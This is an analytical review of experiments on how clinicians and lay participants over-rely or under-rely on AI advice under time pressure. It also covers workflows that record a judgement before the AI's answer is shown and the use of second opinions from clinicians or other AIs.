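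When the aid is very good, less checking can even look like an improvement. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, asked people to find letters hidden in a simulated medical image. Time pressure made them perform worse when they worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. They searched less of the image when time was short, and also when they had the aid. They were following the aid without checking thoroughly. Average performance held up because the aid was usually right, but that would not protect a patient for whom it was wrong.

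The effect of a deadline probably also depends on which step it cuts short. The luggage screeners could take in a red or green signal at a glance, but had to search the bag to check it. When advice is quick to read but slow to check, a deadline should make people more likely to accept it. A language model's answer may run to several paragraphs, and a doctor with 15 seconds might give up on it and go with a first impression. In that case, a deadline should reduce reliance. This conjecture would reconcile some of the results, but none of these experiments varied reading time and checking time separately. It may also matter whether people see the advice before or after making their own judgement, and a puzzle experiment compared the two orders under time pressure (see the next section).

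A deadline can also increase reliance without affecting checking. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 members of the public pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants decided whether the two photographs showed the same person, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system that was right 92% of the time, and gave a final answer. They could not check the system's answer against the faces, however long they had looked at first.

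Participants still changed their answers more often after a two-second look (17.7% of trials) than after a ten-second one (14.8%). The simplest explanation is that the shorter look produced worse first answers. These disagreed with the system more often, which gave people more chances to switch. Doubt probably played a part too. When the system was wrong, people who had been guessing switched to its answer in 33% of trials, compared with 7% for those who had been definite. A clinician who has barely looked at a scan may accept the AI's answer because they have no firm view of their own.

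Hua and colleagues also expected hurried participants to accept more of the system's errors. When the system was wrong, seeing its answer cut accuracy by 44% of its starting level after a two-second look and by 31% after a ten-second look. The difference fits their prediction but could well be chance, because each person saw only two system errors at each speed. As in the pathology experiment, people relied on the system more when time was short, but there were too few accepted errors to tell whether time pressure made them more common.

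On those same trials, participants who had less time were already less accurate before they saw the system's answer. So a hospital that finds more mistakes on AI-assisted cases during its busiest hours can't assume that over-reliance has grown, because clinicians in a hurry make more mistakes anyway. The luggage screeners, for example, were more likely to miss a weapon under time pressure whether or not they had the aid. If the AI had also missed the weapon, a researcher might have counted the screener's miss as an omission error. To distinguish over-reliance from the general effect of time pressure, researchers need to know how much less accurate people become without AI when they have less time.

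Average reliance can also stay the same while over-reliance rises. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100. With enough time, clinicians follow 72 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones. In a hurry, they follow 68 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. They follow the AI 78 times either way, but over-reliance, the share of wrong answers they follow, rises from 30% to 50%. Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* describes an experiment in which people accepted or rejected automated advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. With 12 seconds per decision instead of 25, they made worse use of the advice and reported a higher workload. It may be more useful to ask whether time pressure makes people worse at telling good advice from bad than whether it makes them trust machines more.

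### From a countdown to a real workload

Few pathologists work under a time limit for each slide. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from the number of specimens, and that people may react differently to that than to a time limit.

The main difference between a countdown on each case and time pressure in clinical work is that clinicians can decide how to divide their time among cases. A pathologist with 60 slides and two hours has an average of two minutes per slide, but could spend 30 seconds on each of 50 simple slides and nine and a half minutes on each of the other ten. A countdown on each case prevents this, so it could exaggerate the harm from time pressure on difficult cases.

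But this freedom also creates a risk, because the AI can influence which cases look simple. If it gives a wrong but unremarkable answer, the pathologist may put the slide among the 50 simple slides and never examine it properly. A countdown experiment would not reveal this, since every image gets the same ten seconds. It also would not reveal the effects of fatigue, because participants in the pathology experiment faced the countdown on only ten images per round, or a couple of minutes, while a clinician may work through a queue for hours.

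Workload also includes interruptions and the amount of information a clinician has to handle. The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues tested both. The simpler scenarios had six pieces of information, including three medicines to prescribe, and the more complex ones had 17, including eight medicines. When the alerts were wrong, students missed the dangerous medicine in 79% of the simple scenarios and 75% of the complex ones, and withheld the safe medicine in 69% and 64% respectively.

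This does not show that complexity is harmless, because the extra information hardly made the dangerous medicine harder to spot. Without any alerts, students missed the danger in 46% of the simple scenarios and 48% of the complex ones. The researchers suspected that the two versions were too similar in difficulty to be a fair test. They contrasted their result with an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, in which people monitored a system for dangerous readings. Participants who saw raw numbers and had to remember the critical values for four kinds of measurement did worse than those who watched gauges with the danger zones marked. Remembering information may therefore be a heavier burden than having more items on a list.

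Lyell and colleagues also cite a study by Kate Goddard and colleagues in which general practitioners received computer advice while choosing drugs for written cases. Harder cases lowered the doctors' accuracy before they saw any advice, but did not change how often they accepted wrong advice (commission errors).

The interruptions in the prescribing experiment made no clear difference either. When the alerts were wrong, interrupted students withheld the safe medicine slightly less often (in 59% of scenarios against 69%), but the difference could be due to chance. The interruptions came only while students were viewing the drug reference, so they also show that 116 of the 120 students opened it when the alerts were wrong. Those students could have used the reference to catch the software's errors, but 79% of the 116 still missed the dangerous medicine.

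Many of the students had probably looked up the medicine named in the alert but not the dangerous one, which had no alert. More time would not necessarily have helped, since the alert had led them to check the wrong medicine. For the safe medicine, they may well have opened the right page and obeyed the alert anyway. This fits with the "looking but not seeing" described earlier and is a reason to doubt that time stress is the main cause of over-reliance. The students had no countdown, yet they made far more errors of this kind than the pathologists did with one. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the students' errors show that people can follow a lot of bad advice without being in a hurry.

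### Alert fatigue

A heavy workload can also make clinicians rely less on the software. Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss alerts without considering them after too many earlier ones have proved useless. A typical example is a nurse who dismisses sepsis alerts by reflex.

The error rates of the Epic Sepsis Model (see the opening section) illustrate the choice such a nurse faces. If each alert concerns a different patient, about three of every 25 alerts would be for patients who have sepsis, and roughly six more patients would have sepsis without any alert. At five minutes each, checking all 25 alerts would take over two hours. A nurse might manage this on a quiet day, but on a busy one might dismiss all the alerts in under a minute.

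Dismissing the three correct alerts is under-reliance. This is understandable when the system is usually wrong, but those three patients may be treated late. The same nurse may also have no time to look closely at patients without an alert, and may assume that no alert means they are well. Missing any of the other six patients whom the nurse would otherwise have noticed is then an omission error. A busy shift could therefore increase both under-reliance and over-reliance on the same software.

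The number of alerts that clinicians override is not a reliable measure of either problem. A high number may mean that staff are correctly rejecting false alerts. Not every override of a correct alert comes from fatigue, either. The students in the prescribing experiment had seen only a handful of alerts, yet they overrode some of the correct ones, often explaining that the patient took the medicine regularly or needed it for a particular condition. And if nurses override more sepsis alerts on busy shifts, that does not show whether they have also become more willing to trust the software when it gives no alert.

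## Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer

A simple way to protect clinicians from a wrong AI answer is to hide it until they have recorded their own. In this AI-second workflow, a radiologist might read a scan, enter "no fracture", and only then see that the AI has marked one. In the AI-first workflow, the AI's answer is on the screen from the start.

If clinicians record their judgement before seeing the AI's answer, the answer can't anchor that judgement, and any disagreement between the two is hard to overlook. But working in this order may take longer, and a clinician who has committed to a wrong answer may defend it against good advice.

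### Cognitive forcing in ordinary diagnosis

Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer (AI-second) is one form of cognitive forcing, which adds a step to make people think. Doctors tried such steps to reduce their own mistakes before anyone applied them to the use of AI.

The usual justification for a forcing step is dual-process theory, which divides thinking into fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. An experienced doctor who recognises shingles at a glance is thinking fast, and is usually right. A forcing step interrupts the doctor in case this patient is the exception. The doctor might go through a checklist, take a "diagnostic time-out" to ask what doesn't fit, or have to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these steps to aviation as well as medicine.

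Results in emergency medicine have been disappointing. In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues assigned 191 medical students on a four-week emergency rotation either to training in cognitive forcing (145 students) or to a control group (46). All the students then worked through cases on a computer. Two cases had more than one correct diagnosis, so a student who stopped at the first would miss the rest. Two had an uncommon diagnosis, and two tested whether the training made students look for problems that weren't there. The trained students made no fewer diagnostic errors than the control group. BestBETs, which summarises evidence for emergency doctors, searched 615 papers on cognitive forcing and found only two relevant ones, including this trial.

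Norman (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, concludes that teaching doctors to recognise their biases does not reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge has small but consistent benefits. That makes sense, because pausing won't help a student think of a diagnosis they have never learned about.

*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals trained in common thinking errors made fewer mistakes about bipolar disorder in children. Checklists have a mixed record. Two Canadian studies in the review *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* reported more accurate diagnosis in cardiology with a checklist, but in *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of surgical trainees, a checklist of possible diagnoses made no detectable difference. Giving the trainees 30 minutes instead of 15 also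 made no detectable difference, but the shorter deadline was probably not very demanding, since trainees in that group averaged 52 seconds per case, compared with 68 in the other group.

Sherbino's students had to remember to use what they had learned. Software can require clinicians to record a judgement every time, then give them a specific competing answer to compare with their own. The disappointing results of training therefore don't rule out having clinicians record their judgement first.

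### Three designs tested on the public

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested an answer and explained it. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

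The researchers tried three forcing designs:

- **Update:** participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their minds. This is AI-second.
- **Wait:** a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- **On demand:** the suggestion stayed hidden unless participants clicked to see it.

They compared these with two ordinary displays that showed the suggestion immediately, and with no AI at all.

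| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed it on the first ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: first ingredient correct | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: both ingredients correct | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| All questions: first ingredient correct | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: both ingredients correct | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing cut over-reliance on the first ingredient from 64% to 48%. This is a useful reduction, but when the AI was wrong, participants still did much worse than people who had no AI. For the complete answer, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

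Overall accuracy didn't improve. Participants did better when the AI was wrong, so they presumably did a little worse when it was right. The figures for the first ingredient imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. So the forcing designs probably replaced some over-reliance with under-reliance.

The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to think that recording an answer first works better than making people wait.

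Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that the most effective designs were the least popular. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary displays (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). But on average they trusted the forcing designs only slightly less and were only slightly less willing to use them often, and both differences could be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that people did best on the AI's errors with the systems they liked and trusted least. Part of this correlation is to be expected, since anyone who distrusts an AI will reject more of its mistakes.

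The benefits may also have been uneven. The researchers concluded that forcing mostly helped people who already enjoyed mental effort, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition". Among participants who scored high on this trait, forcing cut over-reliance on the first ingredient from 77% to 57%. Among those who scored low, over-reliance fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

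However, the two reductions, 20 and 13 points, differ by only seven points. If the four averages are treated as independent, the standard error of that difference is about 11 points, so the two groups may have benefited equally. A later study is consistent with the researchers' conclusion, though. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on judging the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

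### Radiologists who went first

Clinicians have more knowledge to draw on than people guessing at carbohydrates, so their first answers should be more useful. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own.

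The AI gave every finding a confidence score and put a red triangle beside those that scored 60% or more. Findings that score just under and just over 60% should look about equally suspicious, so any sudden jump in how often radiologists report them is probably due to anchoring on the triangle. In the AI-first group, radiologists reported 20% of findings that scored from 55% to 59% and 48% of those that scored from 60% to 65%. In the AI-second group, the figures were 25% and 40%. The triangle seems to have had roughly half as much influence on radiologists who had already given their own answer.

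This had little effect on accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the correct answer is most certain. When the AI was wrong about these, the AI-first group got 62% right and the AI-second group 66%. The standard error of that difference is about 4.5 points, so it could easily be chance. When the AI was right, the AI-first group did slightly better, at 96% against 94%. Across all findings, the AI-first group got 91% right and the AI-second group 90%.

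The AI-second group changed their answers on only 70 of 10,560 findings, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. They should probably have changed far more. The AI was 94% accurate overall and the radiologists about 90%, and they disagreed on roughly 13% of findings. Each finding is either present or absent, so one side was right in every disagreement, and the AI must have been right in about two-thirds of them.

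So most of the radiologists' resistance to the AI was under-reliance. They may have disliked changing their answers, or found it tedious to reopen a case they had finished. They also rated the AI less useful than the AI-first group did.

Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer did not seem to slow the radiologists down, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. But the fastest radiologist averaged just over a minute and the slowest more than six. With so few people and such wide variation, the experiment could easily have missed a delay of half a minute per case.

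### Physicians working with a language model

The largest of these trials with clinicians reached a different result. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reported on 70 American physicians who worked through up to six written cases in an hour. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up to analyse each case, compare its diagnoses with the physician's, and comment on where they agreed and disagreed. The researchers randomly assigned 27 physicians to AI-first and 43 to AI-second.

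| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources, such as reference works and Google | 75% |
| AI-second | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |

The 75% is the AI-second physicians' score on their first answers, given before they saw the AI's, not the score of a separate control group. Some of their improvement to 82% may therefore have come from looking at the case a second time.

The AI-first workflow scored three points higher than AI-second, but the difference could be due to chance. The plausible range runs from about two points in favour of AI-second to eight in favour of AI-first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most for treatment, AI-first scored 8.9 points higher, with a plausible range of 1 to 16 points.

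AI-first may have done better on these decisions partly because the AI was good. It averaged 87% on its own, so physicians who anchored on it usually had a sensible starting point. The AI-second physicians also seem to have received a less independent second opinion, because they began the conversation by pasting in their own answers along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's view, but its analysis still drifted towards that view.

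According to an earlier version of the paper, *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues measured this drift in 58 cases by comparing the AI's output in both workflows with the first answers of the AI-second physicians. All three of a physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's output in 1 of 29 cases when the AI had not seen the physician's answers, and in 14 of 29 when it had. For next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%.

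Showing the AI the physician's answer before it does its own analysis could do real harm. A physician who wrongly suspects pneumonia may get back a list of diagnoses that includes pneumonia and take that as independent support. This resembles the false confirmation that Rosbach and colleagues studied in pathology, except that here the physician's mistake can cause the AI's. A fairly easy fix is to have the software save the AI's analysis before passing it the physician's answer. An AI that reads only the scan doesn't have this problem.

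About 95% of the physicians in each workflow group said they would use the tool in their daily work, which suggests that physicians may not dislike forcing as much as online participants did. But people who volunteer for a study of AI probably like AI more than their colleagues do. Patients may prefer AI-second. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026), people's aversion to doctors using diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor made an independent assessment first.

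### Why a trial needs planted errors

None of this, including the average scores, shows which workflow led the physicians to follow more wrong advice. The researchers did not plant any errors in the AI's advice, and a good AI makes too few errors on its own to measure over-reliance.

Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, and that doctors are right whenever they follow good advice or reject bad advice. Doctors who see the AI's answer first follow 86 of the right answers and eight of the ten wrong ones, so they get 88 cases right. Doctors who record their own judgement first follow 78 of the right answers and four of the wrong ones, so they get 84 right. The first group gets four more cases right, even though it follows 80% of the AI's wrong answers (its over-reliance rate), compared with 40% for the second group.

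The trial's closest measure of harm is the number of AI-second cases in which scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell after the physician saw the AI's analysis. Scores fell in 12 of the 146 cases and rose in 52. The trial has no equivalent figure for AI-first because those physicians never recorded what they would have done alone. AI-second therefore has a practical advantage for hospitals, since it leaves a record of every changed answer and staff can count how many got worse after the physician saw the AI's analysis.

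A clearer test comes from teaching. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) gave trainee teachers 12 classroom scenarios and asked them to choose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group made a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, and the other saw the recommendation first. Half of the recommendations were right and half contained a deliberate error. When the advice was wrong, the odds of a fully correct answer were 1.9 times as high for trainees who judged first, and their odds of copying the bad recommendation completely were 0.40 times those of the other group. For example, if trainees who saw the AI's recommendation first completely copied half of the bad ones, those who judged first would copy about 29%.

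When the AI's advice was right, trainees who judged first had 0.82 times the odds of a correct answer of those who saw the advice first. This difference could be due to chance, but Yan notes that the experiment was not designed to show that the two workflows were equally good in such cases.

A small loss like this can outweigh the gain if the AI is usually right. Suppose AI-first clinicians answer 80% of cases correctly when the advice is right and 40% when it is wrong. Yan's odds ratios imply that AI-second would lower the first figure to about 77% and raise the second to about 56%. AI-second would therefore improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong in more than about one case in six. With a more accurate AI, a hospital would need another reason to choose AI-second, such as the AI's errors being especially dangerous.

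A variant is to show the AI's answer only when it contradicts the person's own. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* describes an experiment that tried this with people judging photographs of faces. They kept their correct answer 84% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted them, but they also kept their wrong answer 41% of the time when the AI was right. Overall performance was about the same as when everyone saw the advice.

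### A direct test under time pressure

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of AI-first and AI-second under time pressure. Members of the public prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, and the best medicine was the one that treated the most symptoms. The screen showed everything participants needed to solve the puzzle.

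The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It always gave a short explanation. Participants scored 1 for choosing the best medicine, 0.5 for the second-best and 0 for a wrong one. Over-reliance was the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants followed.

In the second experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, some with timers and some without. One timer counted down the whole session. Another allowed 60 seconds for each alien and turned orange and then red as the time ran out. AI-second participants had a further 20 seconds to reconsider after seeing the AI's answer. The limits for each alien added pressure, but people could go over them.

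| | Timers | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| AI-first | No | 0.77 | 76 | 0.41 |
| AI-second | No | 0.79 | 79 | 0.36 |
| No AI | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| AI-first | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 0.59 |
| AI-second | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 0.44 |

With AI-first, time pressure raised over-reliance from 0.41 to 0.59, more than chance would readily explain. With AI-second, it rose from 0.36 to 0.44, which could be chance. AI-second participants under time pressure followed bad advice about as often as AI-first participants without time pressure. AI-second did not prevent over-reliance, but under time pressure it kept over-reliance lower than AI-first did (p = 0.04).

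It is tempting to conclude that AI-second is especially useful under time pressure, because the gap between the workflows grew from 0.05 to 0.15. But this growth of 0.10 combines the uncertainty in four separate averages. Their standard errors give:

√(0.04² + 0.04² + 0.04² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.085

The true change in the gap could plausibly be anywhere from a decrease of 0.07 to an increase of 0.27. The first experiment also showed no sign of a larger benefit under time pressure. In that experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and over-reliance was 0.14 lower with AI-second in both conditions. But participants who had worked with timers tended to keep up the pace after the timers disappeared, which would have made the two conditions more alike. AI-second seems to help under time pressure, but nobody has shown that it helps more than it does without time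 pressure.

### The cost in time

Without timers, AI-second took only three seconds longer per puzzle. With them, it took 14 seconds longer, because AI-first participants sped up much more. That makes a big difference to how much people can do in 20 minutes, or 1,200 seconds:

- **AI-first:** 1,200 / 41 ≈ 29 puzzles, and 29 × 0.74 ≈ 22 correct.
- **AI-second:** 1,200 / 55 ≈ 22 puzzles, and 22 × 0.76 ≈ 17 correct.

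If two half-marks count as one correct answer, AI-first participants solved about five more puzzles than AI-second participants, but they also followed more bad advice. About 40% of recommendations were wrong or second-best, and AI-first participants would have followed roughly seven of these in 20 minutes, compared with four for AI-second participants.

Which workflow is better depends on what happens to the puzzles that people don't reach. An unfinished puzzle in a game only means a missed point, but in a hospital those seven extra patients would still need a diagnosis. If a clinician had to see all 29, AI-second would take nearly 27 minutes instead of 20. By the same arithmetic, the clinician would follow about two fewer bad recommendations, and avoiding each one would take roughly three and a half extra minutes. That is probably worth it if the mistake is a missed cancer, but not if it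 is a slightly worse choice between two safe treatments.

Even this may make AI-second look better than it is. Its average score was only 0.02 higher, which is less than one extra correct answer in 29 puzzles and could be chance. People who reject a bad recommendation don't necessarily find the right answer themselves. Some participants probably also rejected good recommendations, as the radiologists did.

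Under time pressure, people did better with either workflow than they would have alone. Without AI, they would have finished about 27 puzzles and got 14 right, so a busy service that found AI-second too slow might not be better off without AI.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to clinicians. Swaroop and colleagues point out that their puzzles were new to everyone, so participants may have been thinking carefully in every workflow. If so, a forcing step would have helped them less than it would help a doctor who usually works by quick recognition. Their AI's explanations were also easy to check. A radiologist can often read a simple scan in seconds, so recording an answer first might add much less than 14 seconds, or it might double the time.

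### Hurrying the first look or the final decision

In AI-second, a deadline can shorten the time clinicians have to form a first judgement or the time they have to decide what to do about the AI's answer. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, limited each phase separately in tasks that involved spatial reasoning and estimating quantities. People followed the AI more when they had longer for the final decision. The effect of shortening the first phase depended on the task. Participants tended to stick to their first answers.

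Hurrying the final decision seems to make people rely on the AI less, whereas in the alien experiment time pressure made people rely on it more with AI-first. This is plausible because a clinician who has written "no fracture" and has five seconds left when the AI disagrees may well keep the original answer, since changing it requires another look at the scan. That would protect the patient when the AI is wrong but harm them when it is right.

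Hurrying the first look could have the opposite effect, as it did in the face-matching experiment in the previous section. But Cao and colleagues' results suggest this won't happen in every task.

A hospital that tries AI-second on a busy service should therefore record how long clinicians spend on each phase. If they rush the first judgement to get to the AI's answer, making that judgement won't protect them much against over-reliance. If they spend nearly all their time on the first judgement, they may ignore good advice from the AI.

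### Saving the extra step for the cases that need it

Using AI-second for only some cases would take less time than using it for all of them. Swaroop and colleagues explored this in the second experiment with a third group, which saw a random mixture of AI-first, AI-second and unaided puzzles. They divided people into those who over-relied more and less, and the puzzles into easy and hard.

Under time pressure, AI-second helped people who over-relied heavily on the AI most on hard puzzles, where it raised their accuracy from 55% to 70%. On easy puzzles, they did about as well with AI-first and worked faster. People who over-relied less had similar accuracy with both workflows. A service could therefore use AI-second only for difficult cases and for clinicians who tend to accept bad advice.

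This idea is promising, but the evidence is weak because it comes from an exploratory analysis of half of one group, probably fewer than 25 people. It helps that people who over-relied on the AI in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. But to identify the heavy over-reliers, a hospital would have to give each clinician many cases with known AI errors, and it might then have to justify giving some senior doctors slower software than their colleagues.

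Identifying hard cases is also difficult. Swaroop and colleagues suggest using the AI's own uncertainty as a guide, but that would miss every case in which the AI is confidently wrong. Mixing workflows may itself increase over-reliance. Without timers, people over-relied more on AI-first puzzles when these were mixed with other workflows than when every puzzle was AI-first. The researchers did not find this effect under time pressure, perhaps because over-reliance was already high.

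### Getting a real first answer

AI-second depends on the clinician actually making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. In the veterinary experiment, the software set every finding to "absent" by default, and radiologists could click a button to reveal the AI's assessment. The participants seem to have taken the first step seriously, but a tired radiologist with a long queue could leave the defaults unchanged and click the button. Free-text boxes have the same weakness, since a doctor can type "unclear" and move on.

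Some people skip this step even when they have support. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the participants were paid volunteers with a facilitator on hand, yet six of the 43 physicians assigned to answer before seeing the AI's answer did not follow the procedure in every case. Some, for example, pasted in the case without their own answers.

Prescribing alerts appear after the doctor enters an order, but entering an order doesn't always require the doctor to judge whether the drug is safe. In the prescribing experiment described earlier, students worked from a list of medicines for each patient, so they could enter orders without making that judgement, and they often obeyed false alerts. A better system would require doctors to record their judgement before it runs the check, but they would have to do this for every drug they prescribe.

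Recording a judgement first does not suit every kind of AI advice. A sepsis alert is useful mainly when it draws a nurse's attention to a patient nobody is assessing, so withholding it until the nurse has recorded a judgement would defeat its purpose.

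## Second opinions from another clinician or another AI

Recording a judgement first still leaves only one clinician to catch the AI's mistakes. A second opinion gives another clinician or another AI a chance to catch them too. The GPT-4 trial in the previous section used the AI as the first or second opinion. This section covers what a further opinion adds when a clinician already has an AI's advice. A further opinion will not always help. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of second opinions written by language models, describes the risk that a plausible one will shift a physician's decision the wrong way.

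### Who sees what, and who decides

| Design | Who sees what, and when | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader on every case | Two clinicians read each case separately, with or without the AI's marks | A further clinician or a meeting, if they disagree |
| Second reader only on disagreement | One clinician and the AI assess each case separately. Other clinicians see both results if these differ | The clinicians who arbitrate |
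| Second AI | One clinician sees the answers of two AIs, either automatically or on request | That clinician |
| Prompt for another look | A clinician reads the case first, and sees the AI's mark only after calling the case normal | The same clinician, or colleagues who review the case |

European breast screening guidelines recommend double reading, in which two clinicians read every case. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* points out that a shortage of experienced radiologists makes double reading hard to sustain in several countries. Screening programmes are therefore interested in using AI to replace some of the human reading.

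The designs catch different mistakes. If a service calls in a second reader only when the AI and the first clinician disagree, nobody rechecks a cancer that both missed. A prompt can't correct the AI's misses either, because the AI marks nothing in those cases. But a prompt can limit over-reliance, as other AI-second workflows can.

### When two people make the same mistake

Suppose an AI misses a cancer, and each of two clinicians follows a wrong AI 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, both fail in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of such cases. If the same AI output misleads both of them on the same cases, both may fail in nearly 30%, and the second clinician adds almost nothing. For anything in between:

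both fail = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is each clinician's chance of failing and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (they always fail together). With p = 0.3 and r = 0.5, both clinicians fail in about 20% of cases.

Two clinicians can make the same mistakes without speaking to each other, because some cases are harder than others. If each follows incorrect AI advice in 10% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, and half the cases are hard, each fails in 30% of cases on average. Both fail in 13% of cases, compared with 9% if their errors were independent.

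These figures also hold only if one clinician's objection is enough to save the patient. In practice, somebody has to settle the disagreement. With independent errors, the two clinicians disagree in 42% of the cases. If an arbiter who sees the same AI output also follows it 30% of the time, they pick the wrong answer in another 12.6%. Together with the 9% in which both clinicians are wrong, the total is about 22%, not much better than 30%.

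Hiding the AI's output from one of the two readers is one way to make their errors less alike. In the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, the median reader working alone missed 29% of the cancers that the AI had not flagged, and 61% when using the AI. If two such readers erred independently, the chance that both missed one of these cancers would be 37% if both used the AI and 18% if only one did. The reader without the AI would lose its help on the cancers it does flag, but the other reader would still have it.

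### Second opinions that people get or ask for

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which members of the public judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI gave its answer on each of 20 reviews and was right on 15. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another person's answer to every review. The researchers chose peers who agreed with the AI often (on 77% of reviews), about half the time, or seldom (30%).

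Over-reliance fell in every group that saw second opinions, but under-reliance rose. With the peers who agreed with the AI most often, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6.1. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the effect on accuracy was:

0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 6.1 ≈ −1.6 percentage points

That could easily be due to chance, and Lu and colleagues detected no change in accuracy. But if the two effects stayed the same at other error rates, these second opinions would improve accuracy only when the AI was wrong in more than about a third of cases, and few hospitals would buy such an AI.

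More accurate peers might have helped more. Each review had only two possible answers, so the peers' accuracy can be calculated from how often they agreed with the AI. It was roughly 72%, 52% and 42% in the three groups, which means two of the groups did no better than guessing. Even the most accurate group repeated 60% of the AI's mistakes.

When a peer disagreed, participants followed the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They seem to have treated disagreement as a reason to doubt the AI, without working out who was right. They may not have been able to work it out, since most of them can't have read the reviews properly. Each review was nearly 300 words long, and the median participant finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds, or about nine seconds per review. A radiologist who examines the scan could make much better use of a colleague's objection.

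In the second experiment, Lu and colleagues told some of the 516 participants that the second opinion came from another AI. The label made no detectable difference, but the opinions still came from the same human peers, so the experiment did not test a real second AI. Two systems trained on similar scans could well miss the same cancers, and a clinician might then take their agreement as proof that the scan was clear.

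The third experiment, with 336 people, let participants request a second opinion by clicking a button. Across everyone who had the button, under-reliance still rose, and the fall in over-reliance could have been due to chance. But among the 31 people whose peers often agreed with the AI and who asked for a second opinion at least once, over-reliance was 47%, against 61% for similar people without the button, and under-reliance was not detectably higher. When the peers seldom agreed with the AI, people who asked also over-relied less, but they under-relied more.

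Requested second opinions may work better than forced ones, but the evidence is weak, partly because Lu and colleagues tested the two in separate experiments. They matched people who asked for an opinion with others of similar age, education and other characteristics, but those who asked may still have been more careful. Participants also weren't good at knowing when to ask. In the high-agreement group, those who used the button asked on 51% of the reviews where the AI was wrong and 47% of those where it was right.

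Under-reliance may be the bigger problem in other settings too. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites work by Cabitza and colleagues in which people using second-opinion systems erred more often by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice.

### A partner in the cockpit

Aviation researchers asked much earlier whether a partner protects people from automation bias. Skitka (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, compared 48 students working alone in a simulated cockpit with 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot flew and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and map while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

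The partner made no detectable difference. According to Skitka's report to NASA, participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six chances for each. The omission rate was therefore 31%, close to the 30% in the example above. If the two students in a pair had missed events independently, and the co-pilot had always spoken up, pairs would have missed only about 0.6 events. The experiment was large enough to detect a benefit of that size, but it could have failed to detect a reduction of half an error.

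Both students were watching the same screen and the same automated aid, so they probably made many of the same mistakes. Each may also have left some of the checking to the other, as people in groups often do. NASA also found automation bias in two-person crews in a parallel study of pilots, but the study had no one-person crews for comparison.

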